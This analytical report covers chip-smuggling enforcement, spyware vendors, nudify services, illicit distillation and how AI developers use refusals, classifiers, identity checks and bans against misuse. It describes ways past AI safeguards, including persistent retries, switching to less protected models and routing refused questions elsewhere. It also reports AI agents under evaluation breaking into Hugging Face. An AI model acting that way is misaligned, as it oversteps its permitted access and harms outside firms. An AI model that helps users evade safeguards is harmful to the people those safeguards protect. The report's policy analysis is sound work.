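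Punishment is also slow. Sun will be sentenced in September 2027, more than two years after the shipments of spring 2025. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer cited by Gerut, says most such investigations take years. But BIS is expanding, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for the 2027 financial year, which would double the workforce for export controls. If Nagin's findings on ordinary crime also apply to brokers, hiring more investigators should deter them better than raising the maximum sentence.

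### A fine against a profit margin

The decision rule from the start of this report can show when the maximum civil fine is large enough to deter a company. Suppose a company makes a $50 million profit by illegally shipping goods worth $100 million. If BIS catches it and imposes the maximum, the fine is $200 million. The expected fine, which is $200 million times the chance of being caught, exceeds the profit only when that chance is above 25%.

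The break-even chance of being caught is the profit divided by the fine. "Never" in the table means that the fine is smaller than the profit, so the shipment is profitable even if the company is certain to be caught.

| Profit margin | Fine of twice the value | Fine equal to the value | Fine of a quarter of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 17% | 33% | Never |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | Never |
| 75% | 38% | 75% | Never |

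If the authorities also confiscate the profit, a company with a 50% margin breaks even at 20% instead of 25%.

The final column is close to a real case. In 2023, BIS imposed its largest penalty, $300 million, on the disk-drive maker Seagate for selling Huawei about $1.1 billion worth of drives. The fine was 27% of the drives' value and, by BIS's estimate, more than twice Seagate's net profit on the sales. The same fine on the same sales at a 50% profit margin would have left the seller $250 million ahead.

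Smuggling chips may be profitable enough to outweigh the expected fine. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price, which is a margin of 33 to 50% on the final sale before costs. At those margins, the maximum fine of twice the sale value deters smugglers only if their chance of receiving it exceeds 17 to 25%. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists eventually detect about 25% of diverted chips, though it considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. No direct measurement exists, so it based the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Detection also doesn't always lead to punishment. If half of the detected shipments led to the maximum fine, the chance of being fined would be 12.5%. For a shipment resold for $100 million at twice its original price, the expected fine would be $25 million, half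 of the $50 million profit before costs.

The fine alone is probably too small to deter a broker with high margins, and a small front company may close without paying it. Individuals also face the threat of prison. A large manufacturer could lose its export rights, its government contracts and the executives involved in a violation, which helps explain why manufacturers mostly obey even though some have higher margins than the brokers.

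### Buyers and lawful gaps

American penalties hardly reach the Chinese buyers. Reselling the restricted chips is legal in China, so distributors there can advertise them. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell them, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors. Like ransomware gangs in Russia, these sellers have a safe haven. The people at risk of arrest are those who handle the chips outside China.

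Buyers can also get computing power without breaking American law. For example, Chinese-owned companies in the United States can buy AI chips there without a licence because the chips don't cross a border. Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers, although Inspur is under US export controls. McGuire wants Congress to bar Chinese companies in the United States from buying or leasing the chips.

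Chinese companies can also rent computing power. Until November 2026, they could generally use restricted chips in a data centre in Malaysia, provided that the chips stayed there and the customer was not on a sanctions list. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. BIS defines "significant" as a combined performance score above 12 million, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days.

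When data centres operate as a single network, the rule adds their scores together to stop companies from dividing one large rental among several sites. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, mostly because of diversion, but exempts American-owned customers. The threshold leaves a new lawful gap below about 760 H100s. If Chinese companies respond as Nvidia did to the 2022 thresholds, many will rent from several unconnected providers.

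### How many chips got through?

Estimates of chip smuggling vary by a factor of five or more, and the central estimates have risen. Most researchers count in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power as the chips being counted.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
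| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smuggled chips made up 1 to 30% of the capacity China acquired in 2024 for running AI models, with a median estimate of 6%. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended that work to 2025.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of smuggled chips and combined them. For the first, it added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted that total down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each might sell, and got 700,000. The two methods use partly separate evidence, so their rough agreement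 is reassuring, though both rely on journalists having found a fair sample.

The first method depends heavily on two unproven cases, the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations, which account for 89% of the listed chips. Epoch AI allows for this by treating the number of chips that reached China as uncertain in each case, but if the Megaspeed chips were found in Malaysia, the estimate would fall noticeably.

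Trade statistics provide evidence of smuggling that does not rely on indictments. In September 2026 Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* noted that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or half that if customs recorded a resale price twice as high. Some of the servers may have been ordinary ones, but the gap makes it likely that smuggling through Malaysia alone was substantial.

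Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power physically in China. Its figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, so the full range for the smuggled share is about a fifth to more than half. If rented chips count too, the share would be about a quarter, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total supply, including foreign cloud services, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

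### Did the controls work?

People who think the controls failed point to those figures. Thousands of restricted chips reached China in single orders, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still produced highly capable models. American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, compares the controls to the joint restrictions that the United States and its allies placed on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Those restrictions slowed the bloc's acquisition of technology but did not stop it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

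Critics add that the controls created a market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. According to Mills, Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chipmakers reached 41%. But rivals can gain share when the leader leaves a market, even if they make few chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI had earlier found that China's domestic chips were spread among many developers and often defective, which makes it harder to train the largest models.

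Supporters of the controls point to how many more chips China could have bought without them. Allen (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the controls held China back, and licence records released in November 2026 support that claim. Companies had applied to send China 3.4 million chips. If those were about as powerful as H100s, they would have more than doubled China's estimated total supply of 2.8 million. Applicants may have asked for more than they expected to get, but companies do not usually seek such quantities of something they already have.

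Smuggled chips also cost more. A developer who pays 1.5 to 2 times the normal price gets half to two-thirds as many chips for the same money. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

The two sides are partly judging the controls against different aims. The controls failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but they probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive there. Nobody can say by how much without knowing what Chinese companies would have bought without them. Chinese developers have also had other ways to keep up, including distillation, which chip controls don't prevent.

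The licences matter more to this argument than most of the smuggling cases because BIS approved 879,868 chips in six months, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. If all of them arrive, the government will have greatly weakened its own controls, and later changes in Chinese AI will be weak evidence of whether penalties deter smugglers.

### What carries over to AI misuse

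The controls work as well as they do because advanced chips are expensive, come from very few manufacturers and can be counted. Investigators can compare the chips Megaspeed imported with the chips inspectors found there, and one country's exports with another's imports. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to do more to track where their chips are.

Someone who steals a developer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leaves the original in place and can send the copy abroad without a freight company. A US rule issued in January 2025 created an export classification for certain AI model weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally removed the classification in November 2026.

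Open-weight models are even less like an H200, and closer to the cheap microcontrollers in cars and washing machines, which export controls have largely failed to keep out of Russian weapons. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in those weapons, 72% of them originally American. Congress acknowledged in 2018 that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective. Smugglers still have to get microcontrollers across a border and buy another one for each new customer, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it.

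Developers can control access to a model through their own service more easily than they can control copied weights, because they can refuse a customer, as the seller of the 750 servers did. The new rule on renting chips takes the same approach, but its threshold is far above the computing power a fraud gang or hacktivist would use. A company can justify spending weeks investigating a $170 million order, but not a $20-a-month AI subscription. Holding AI companies liable even without intent would give them a reason to check more carefully, but they would probably have to rely on automated checks, which a patient fraudster can test repeatedly at little expense.

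## Do technology firms obey rules against AI misuse?

Large chip manufacturers mostly obeyed export controls because they had far more to lose than the brokers. Other technology firms behave similarly when someone objects to how they use AI or let others use it. A firm usually complies when the objecting authority can act against its assets, customers or staff. The authority must also be willing to use that power, and governments often hold back for reasons unrelated to the misuse.

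### Spyware vendors

Spyware vendors sell software, mostly to governments, that secretly reads the contents of a phone. Some now use AI, and Anthropic caught a few of them using Claude. Governments and technology companies have tried to restrain this trade with blacklists, sanctions, lawsuits and voluntary codes, so it is a good test of what makes a firm stop.

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything. In November 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NSO on the Entity List, which means that exporters need a licence to sell it US technology, for supplying spyware to governments that had used it against journalists, activists and others. The indirect effects hurt NSO more than the licence requirement. The rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt, and the American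 defence contractor L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its technology after the White House objected.

American investors took control of NSO Group in October 2025 for "tens of millions of dollars", according to SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025). NSO was sold in 2019 at a reported value of about $1 billion. The buyers did not disclose the new valuation, and debts complicate the comparison, but the company had probably lost most of its value.

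NSO responded to the blacklisting by trying to get off the list while staying in the business. Panagiotopoulos (2026) found in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that the company spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024 and reportedly hired more than 15 lobbying, law and public relations firms. NSO's new chairman, David Friedman, was President Trump's ambassador to Israel and once his bankruptcy lawyer. American ownership might make the listing redundant, because the Entity List covers only foreign companies. So far NSO is still on the list, and the National Security Council turned its lobbyists away in May 2025.

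### What WhatsApp won in court

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO for using its systems to target about 1,400 users in 2019. A jury awarded $167 million in punitive damages in 2025, but Judge Phyllis Hamilton found this excessive and cut it to about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The reduced award was less than NSO's standard price for European governments, which trial evidence showed had been $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time.

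Hamilton also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. This order was the greater threat because NSO had argued that it could put the company out of business, but the threat depends on whether WhatsApp can prove a violation. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt after a Meta investigator linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their behaviour and connections to its servers. Hamilton refused in October because the evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

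WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because it feared that spyware firms would learn to avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. A court order, unlike an account ban, requires evidence that the other side can examine. The judge's position is reasonable, since NSO is entitled to contest the accusation, but it leaves NSO much less likely to be punished than detected.

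### The rest of the trade

Intellexa, which makes the Predator spyware, is harder to pin down than NSO because it consists of several companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary, North Macedonia and elsewhere. The United States put it on the Entity List in July 2023 and sanctioned seven people linked to it in 2024, but it kept selling. Google has linked Intellexa to at least 15 of the 70 zero-day attacks its analysts have documented since 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Predator Spyware Maker Intellexa Evades Sanctions, New Victims Identified*. The security company Recorded Future found signs that Kazakhstan was using Predator until at least August 2025.

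In December 2025 the US Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people. The Record called this a stark reversal of the Biden administration's policy. American officials reportedly said the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If so, the sanctions may have worked on those individuals, and lifting them gives others a reason to do the same. But the Treasury published little evidence, and an outsider could equally conclude that sanctions on spyware vendors now end when the president changes.

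Punishing individual spyware companies has not shrunk the market. According to The Record, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 31 American investors in spyware companies in 2024, up from 11 in 2023, although part of the rise may reflect better research. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*, reports that the Council also found that brokers and resellers arranged sales that export controls would otherwise have prevented. Middlemen also get around export controls in the chip trade.

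Google's analysts attributed more zero-day attacks in 2025 to spyware vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups, for the first time since they began counting (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026, *Look What You Made Us Patch*). The count includes only discovered attacks, and Google thinks the vendors have become better at hiding, so it may understate their share.

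### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree rules for the spyware trade. Its first product was a voluntary, non-binding code for governments (UK government, *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*, 2025). Twenty-seven countries have signed it. According to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Israel and India, where important vendors are based, are not taking part.

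Britain and France set out guidelines for commercial hacking firms on 11 November 2026. They ask firms to vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed them, though the United States did. There is no penalty for ignoring them, and Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, expects any pressure to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export. Campaigners had asked for more, including compulsory "kill switches", according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

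A study cited in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* found little evidence that any signatory had changed how it handles these tools. It also found vendors or their infrastructure in seven of the signatory countries. The Tech Accord is a coalition of technology companies, some of them targets of spyware, so it has an interest in stricter rules. It is still plausible that little has changed, because the customers are security agencies that value the tools. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs also thinks many governments are unlikely to accept any mechanism that would hold them accountable.

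The vendors do care about their reputation within the Pall Mall Process. NSO has advertised its safeguards as "closely aligning" with Pall Mall principles and implied that it took part. British and French officials replied that they had never invited it and that anyone could respond to their public consultation. A reputation for responsibility evidently has commercial value to NSO, but the company can try to acquire one without changing whom it sells to.

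### Services that make sexual images of real people

"Nudify" services use AI to turn a photograph into a fake nude. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 such sites in 2025 and found that together they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. Most relied on mainstream American companies for hosting or sign-in.

The main American law on these images, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can penalise those that don't. The Act covers the person who posts the image and the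 platform that hosts it, but it may not cover a nudify site that only delivers the picture to its customer, because that may not count as publishing.

Local authorities have used older laws against the sites themselves. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites under consumer protection law. By June 2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. A site with customers everywhere loses little by blocking California, so part of this result is that sites kept operating elsewhere. Clothoff, one of the best-known services, has proved harder to stop. Journalists have traced people behind it to Belarus, and a New Jersey teenager who sued in 2025 had to sue a company in the British Virgin Islands.

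App stores can act faster than courts. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American campaign group, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people in photographs. Together the apps had been downloaded 705 million times. Apple then removed 28 and Google suspended 31. Both companies already had rules against such apps and had taken a share of the apps' revenue. Publicity prompted them to apply those rules without any new law.

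### What xAI changed

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok's developer, xAI, owned X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is especially uncertain, but the scale was clearly large.

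The company restricted Grok's image features twice within a week. On 9 January 2026, after ministers in several countries complained, it limited image-making through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The British government called this insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. That day X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

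No court had ruled against xAI and no regulator had fined it over these images, so the legal pressure consisted only of threats, apart from the blocks in Malaysia and Indonesia. Both countries restored access after X gave them assurances. The announced ban on editing photographs applied everywhere, but a second restriction, on generating new images of real people in underwear or similar clothing, applied only where such images are illegal. A company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to vary its rules with local law.

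The changes were also incomplete. Reporters at Reuters tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the subjects had not consented. It produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The tests were small, and the reporters chose the requests themselves. They also found that Grok's public account had stopped producing the flood of images that caused the scandal. The company had fixed the public account more thoroughly than private use, and regulators in California, Brussels and Paris continued to press it.

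### Distillation by Chinese AI companies

Anthropic accepts that distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger one's outputs, is generally legitimate. It objects to what it calls illicit distillation, which is large-scale, covert and unauthorised, and usually relies on accounts opened with false identities or stolen payment cards. It blames seven Chinese companies for such campaigns since February 2026 and says it has high confidence in the attributions.

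The table gives Anthropic's counts for the five companies with a stated total. An exchange is one request and the model's response. The daily averages assume each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
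| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast during the two weeks that Anthropic measured. Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has recorded. Alibaba used the results to help train several versions of its Qwen models, and used Claude to help build its own development tools. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. This move and Zhipu's switch to less protected models when one proved too difficult are further examples of displacement.

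Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers who sent them, who thought they were getting answers from a Chinese model. One customer was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, whose requests revealed passwords in current use. Another, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of one person. DeepSeek also relayed requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

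### The dispute over distillation

The Next Web reported that three American security agencies issued an advisory on 8 September 2026 accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

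Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in portraying their progress as theft and in persuading Washington to restrict them. Outsiders cannot examine its account records. Critics add that American developers trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claim over pirated books. People also disagree about how much distillation helped Chinese models catch up. Reuters quoted an American official who thought it was the main reason they had closed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

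If Anthropic's evidence is accurate, the worst of the alleged conduct was wrong even if distillation is entirely acceptable. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud whatever the accounts are for, and a company that secretly sends its customers' data to a foreign rival is deceiving them. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, but it has little bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

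So far the companies have faced almost no consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Two of the seven companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the list, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. Like the Iranian hackers who were already under sanctions, they had less to lose from new penalties.

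Sanctions could still hurt Alibaba badly, because its shares trade in New York and it rents computing power to American customers. Yet it allegedly ran the largest campaign of all. Washington was licensing it to buy Nvidia chips in the same period, so it could reasonably have expected the United States to put trade with China ahead of Anthropic's complaint. MiniMax was more discreet. According to Anthropic, it set up a shell company with no visible link to itself to sell access to American models and collect the conversations.

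The Chinese government has more power over these companies than any other authority. It has little reason to punish them for copying American models, but it has strict laws on sending data abroad, and it presumably does not want a state-owned company's passwords sent to an American server. If Chinese regulators ever act against the practice, their aim will more likely be to protect Chinese secrets than Anthropic's.

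### Promises by AI developers

AI developers also decide who may use their models and for what. Much of what they do about misuse began as voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models for dangerous uses before release, share information about risks and protect their models' weights from theft. Other companies joined later.

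In 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these promises. The average was just over half the available points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. A company with a low score may still be keeping its promises, since it may protect its weights well but prefer not to explain how. But if nobody can check whether a company keeps a promise, its reputation depends little on doing so, and norms put little pressure on it to comply.

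Promises with deadlines are easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. These frameworks describe how a company will handle severe risks, such as its AI helping someone make biological weapons. Most of the leading American developers met the deadline. xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. It took about six and suffered no obvious penalty for the delay.

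Companies also drop promises that their competitors have not made. Anthropic had promised not to train more powerful models unless its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while its rivals continued. That may be correct, but the same argument applies to almost any promise that puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Companies are most likely to keep commitments that burden them little or also protect them, such as banning fraudsters who pay with stolen cards.

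Public pressure has changed some practices. No Canadian law required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account to the police, so ministers could threaten legislation but had no offence to charge. After they summoned OpenAI's executives in February 2026, the company told them that it had lowered its threshold for alerting the police and would have reported the account under the new rules. Reputational pressure, backed by the prospect of a law, led to the change in about two weeks.

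### Legal pressure in late 2026

Several authorities have since turned to legal enforcement. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which AI agents that the company was evaluating broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI built AI without adequate safeguards. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law, CBS News reported, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Since 2 August, the EU has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

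The Hugging Face break-in was not misuse, because OpenAI did not want it to happen, but the legal theory could still matter for misuse. If a court holds that a developer must take reasonable care over what its models do to outsiders, victims of a fraud or a bombing will argue that the duty also covers what customers do with the models.

OpenAI has changed its conduct, but mostly before these cases. It paused some training for two weeks in August and again from 20 September to 1 October, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Those steps came weeks before California sued. Fear of the law may have contributed, since the FTC had begun its inquiry that summer, but the company had other strong reasons to act. Its agents had attacked another firm, customers were watching, and a repeat could have been far more damaging. Anthropic has told investors that the FTC inquiry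 could lead to changes in how it designs its models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission might open formal investigations of both companies that month. Some lawyers doubt that the EU's powers cover models still in testing.

The FTC's approach gives voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving consumers. A California law in force since January 2026 goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Such laws make promises more expensive to break, but they may also encourage companies to promise less, since a developer can revise its framework before violating it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

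### How law and reputation work together

In most of these cases, concern for reputation has changed firms' behavior faster than law has, mainly where the public could see that behavior. Apple and Google removed apps within days of a report, and X acted on Grok's public account within weeks. Reputation also affects some spyware vendors. In early 2025 Paragon, an Israeli firm that presents itself as a more careful alternative to NSO, stopped supplying Italy after WhatsApp revealed that Paragon's spyware had been used against a journalist and activists there. Paragon wanted American customers, for whom the scandal was a problem.

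Legal measures had the most effect when they changed how a firm's business partners behaved. The court award cost NSO less than the value of one contract, but the Entity List made lenders and buyers wary of NSO for years, although no judge had found the company guilty of anything. Blacklisting works because other companies fear trouble, so it is strongest when they expect the government to persist. The relief given to people linked to Intellexa and the reprieve for DeepSeek both weaken that expectation.

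Norms and penalties both work poorly on a firm such as Clothoff, which has no good reputation to protect and no known assets where its victims live. But its customers reach it through search engines, hosting companies and payment services that have reputations to protect and assets in those places.

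## What stops actors who are not deterred?

AI developers and likely victims can still stop someone who ignores both norms and penalties. Developers check identities before giving access to powerful tools, use refusals and classifiers to block harmful requests, and ban accounts once they notice misuse. Likely victims strengthen their defences against attacks that get past these measures.

### Refusals and classifiers

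Developers train their models to refuse requests that look harmful. Some also use classifiers, separate programs that check traffic and block dangerous requests even when the model would have answered.

The clearest sign that such safeguards can frustrate a determined actor comes from Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling its models. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to extract the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's extra safeguards on cyber requests spoiled the results until Zhipu gave up. Its staff switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American developer's leading model, because they judged both less protected.

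Zhipu may not have lost much, since it replaced Fable with another company's best model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. Anthropic is also the only source for this account, and it has an interest in showing that its newest safeguards work.

A bird flu case suggests a larger effect. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who had spent weeks planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that Claude's help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model could have given.

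Refusals are less reliable against someone who keeps trying. An Iranian operator used free accounts to develop malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent afterwards. The operator still used Claude to build spyware that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots.

A 90% refusal rate can reduce harm by much less than 90%. If an operator needs only one useful answer and each request has an independent 10% chance of getting it, the chance of at least one success in ten requests is 65%. Refusals do more to stop people who give up early or who need a long series of correct answers. Repeated refusals can also alert the developer to an account it should investigate.

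Classifiers have most trouble with requests that could serve good or bad purposes. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The classifier also did little to impede two projects on toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge new research. Anthropic concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a scientist's intentions in such fields.

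Fraud can be just as hard to see in a single conversation. The dating-app network that Anthropic disrupted ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Only someone who knew that the apps advertised their personas as human could have recognized the deception.

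### Identity checks

Anthropic can demand an identity check when an account shows signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. A trusted-access programme is stricter, because the developer offers a restricted ability only to people whose work it has vetted. Anthropic now considers such programmes the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities.

There is some evidence that restricting access works. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The criminal stole customers' access keys but failed in more than a dozen attempts to reach the model. Anthropic also says it has seen no attempt to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. That is weaker evidence, because would-be distillers may have found the public models good enough.

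An identity check can confirm a person's name without revealing what they intend to do. The scientists in the biological cases had real jobs, and some could probably pass a check that covered only identity and employer. A state agency can give its staff genuine documents for a cover job. Criminals can use stolen identities, and *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon had seen attackers use deepfakes against the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges.

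Checks also burden honest users. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection of essays by American and Chinese experts, Qi Haotian warns that broad restrictions could hold back poorer countries. He would limit controls to clearly defined high-risk uses, which would also cost developers less.

Some checks work regardless of which AI model a person uses. Michael O'Hanlon, another contributor to the collection, favours screening people who seek advanced tools for making genetic material. Someone who got a dangerous design from an unmonitored model would still need those tools to turn it into a virus.

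### Account bans and shared intelligence

A ban is most useful before an actor finishes building a tool. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, apparently for the surveillance vendor S2T. The project was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no sign that S2T had used it to infiltrate private groups or break into phones.

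A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and can compile a file on any phone number without a court order. Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledges that this disrupted only the design work. The platform was already in use, and it runs on local computers with local AI models.

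A weapons group in northern Yemen had also prepared to work without Claude. Its members were writing guidance software for rockets and missiles, and Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the rocket had failed. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline.

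Users banned by an AI developer often return under another name. One person in Bangladesh ran a fake-news operation through 29 Claude accounts. One platform that supplied Claude to life scientists in blocked countries came back after a ban, and the platform's developer then changed it to send more permissive models the questions that Claude would refuse.

Developers share intelligence to make it harder for actors to switch to another developer's model. Sharing also helps find the people involved, as it did with the Kenyan influence campaign. The dating-app network used other developers' models for photographs and suggested replies. A ban by Anthropic alone would have left those parts working, so Anthropic also shared its findings with those developers.

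There is less evidence that sharing information about people who misuse AI keeps them out. Anthropic also told other AI companies and governments about the life-science platform, and the platform's operator still came back. Sharing helps only among companies that take part, and Lee observed that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products. Kyle Chan, the lead author of the Brookings collection, wants the United States and China to exchange information about people who try to misuse AI. That would close part of the gap if both governments trusted the information. A mistaken match on a shared list could also shut an innocent customer out of several services at once.

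### Stronger defences for likely targets

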